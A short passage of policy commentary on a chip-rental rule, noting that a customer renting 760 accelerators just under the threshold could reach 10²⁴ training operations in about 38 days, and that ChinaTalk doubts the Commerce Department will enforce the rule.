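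The rule covers who rents the chips but does not cover which jobs they run. At the rate used for the example cluster, a customer renting 760 accelerators, just under the threshold, could perform 7.9 × 10²³ operations in a month. That customer would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the strictest proposed ban on training. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.
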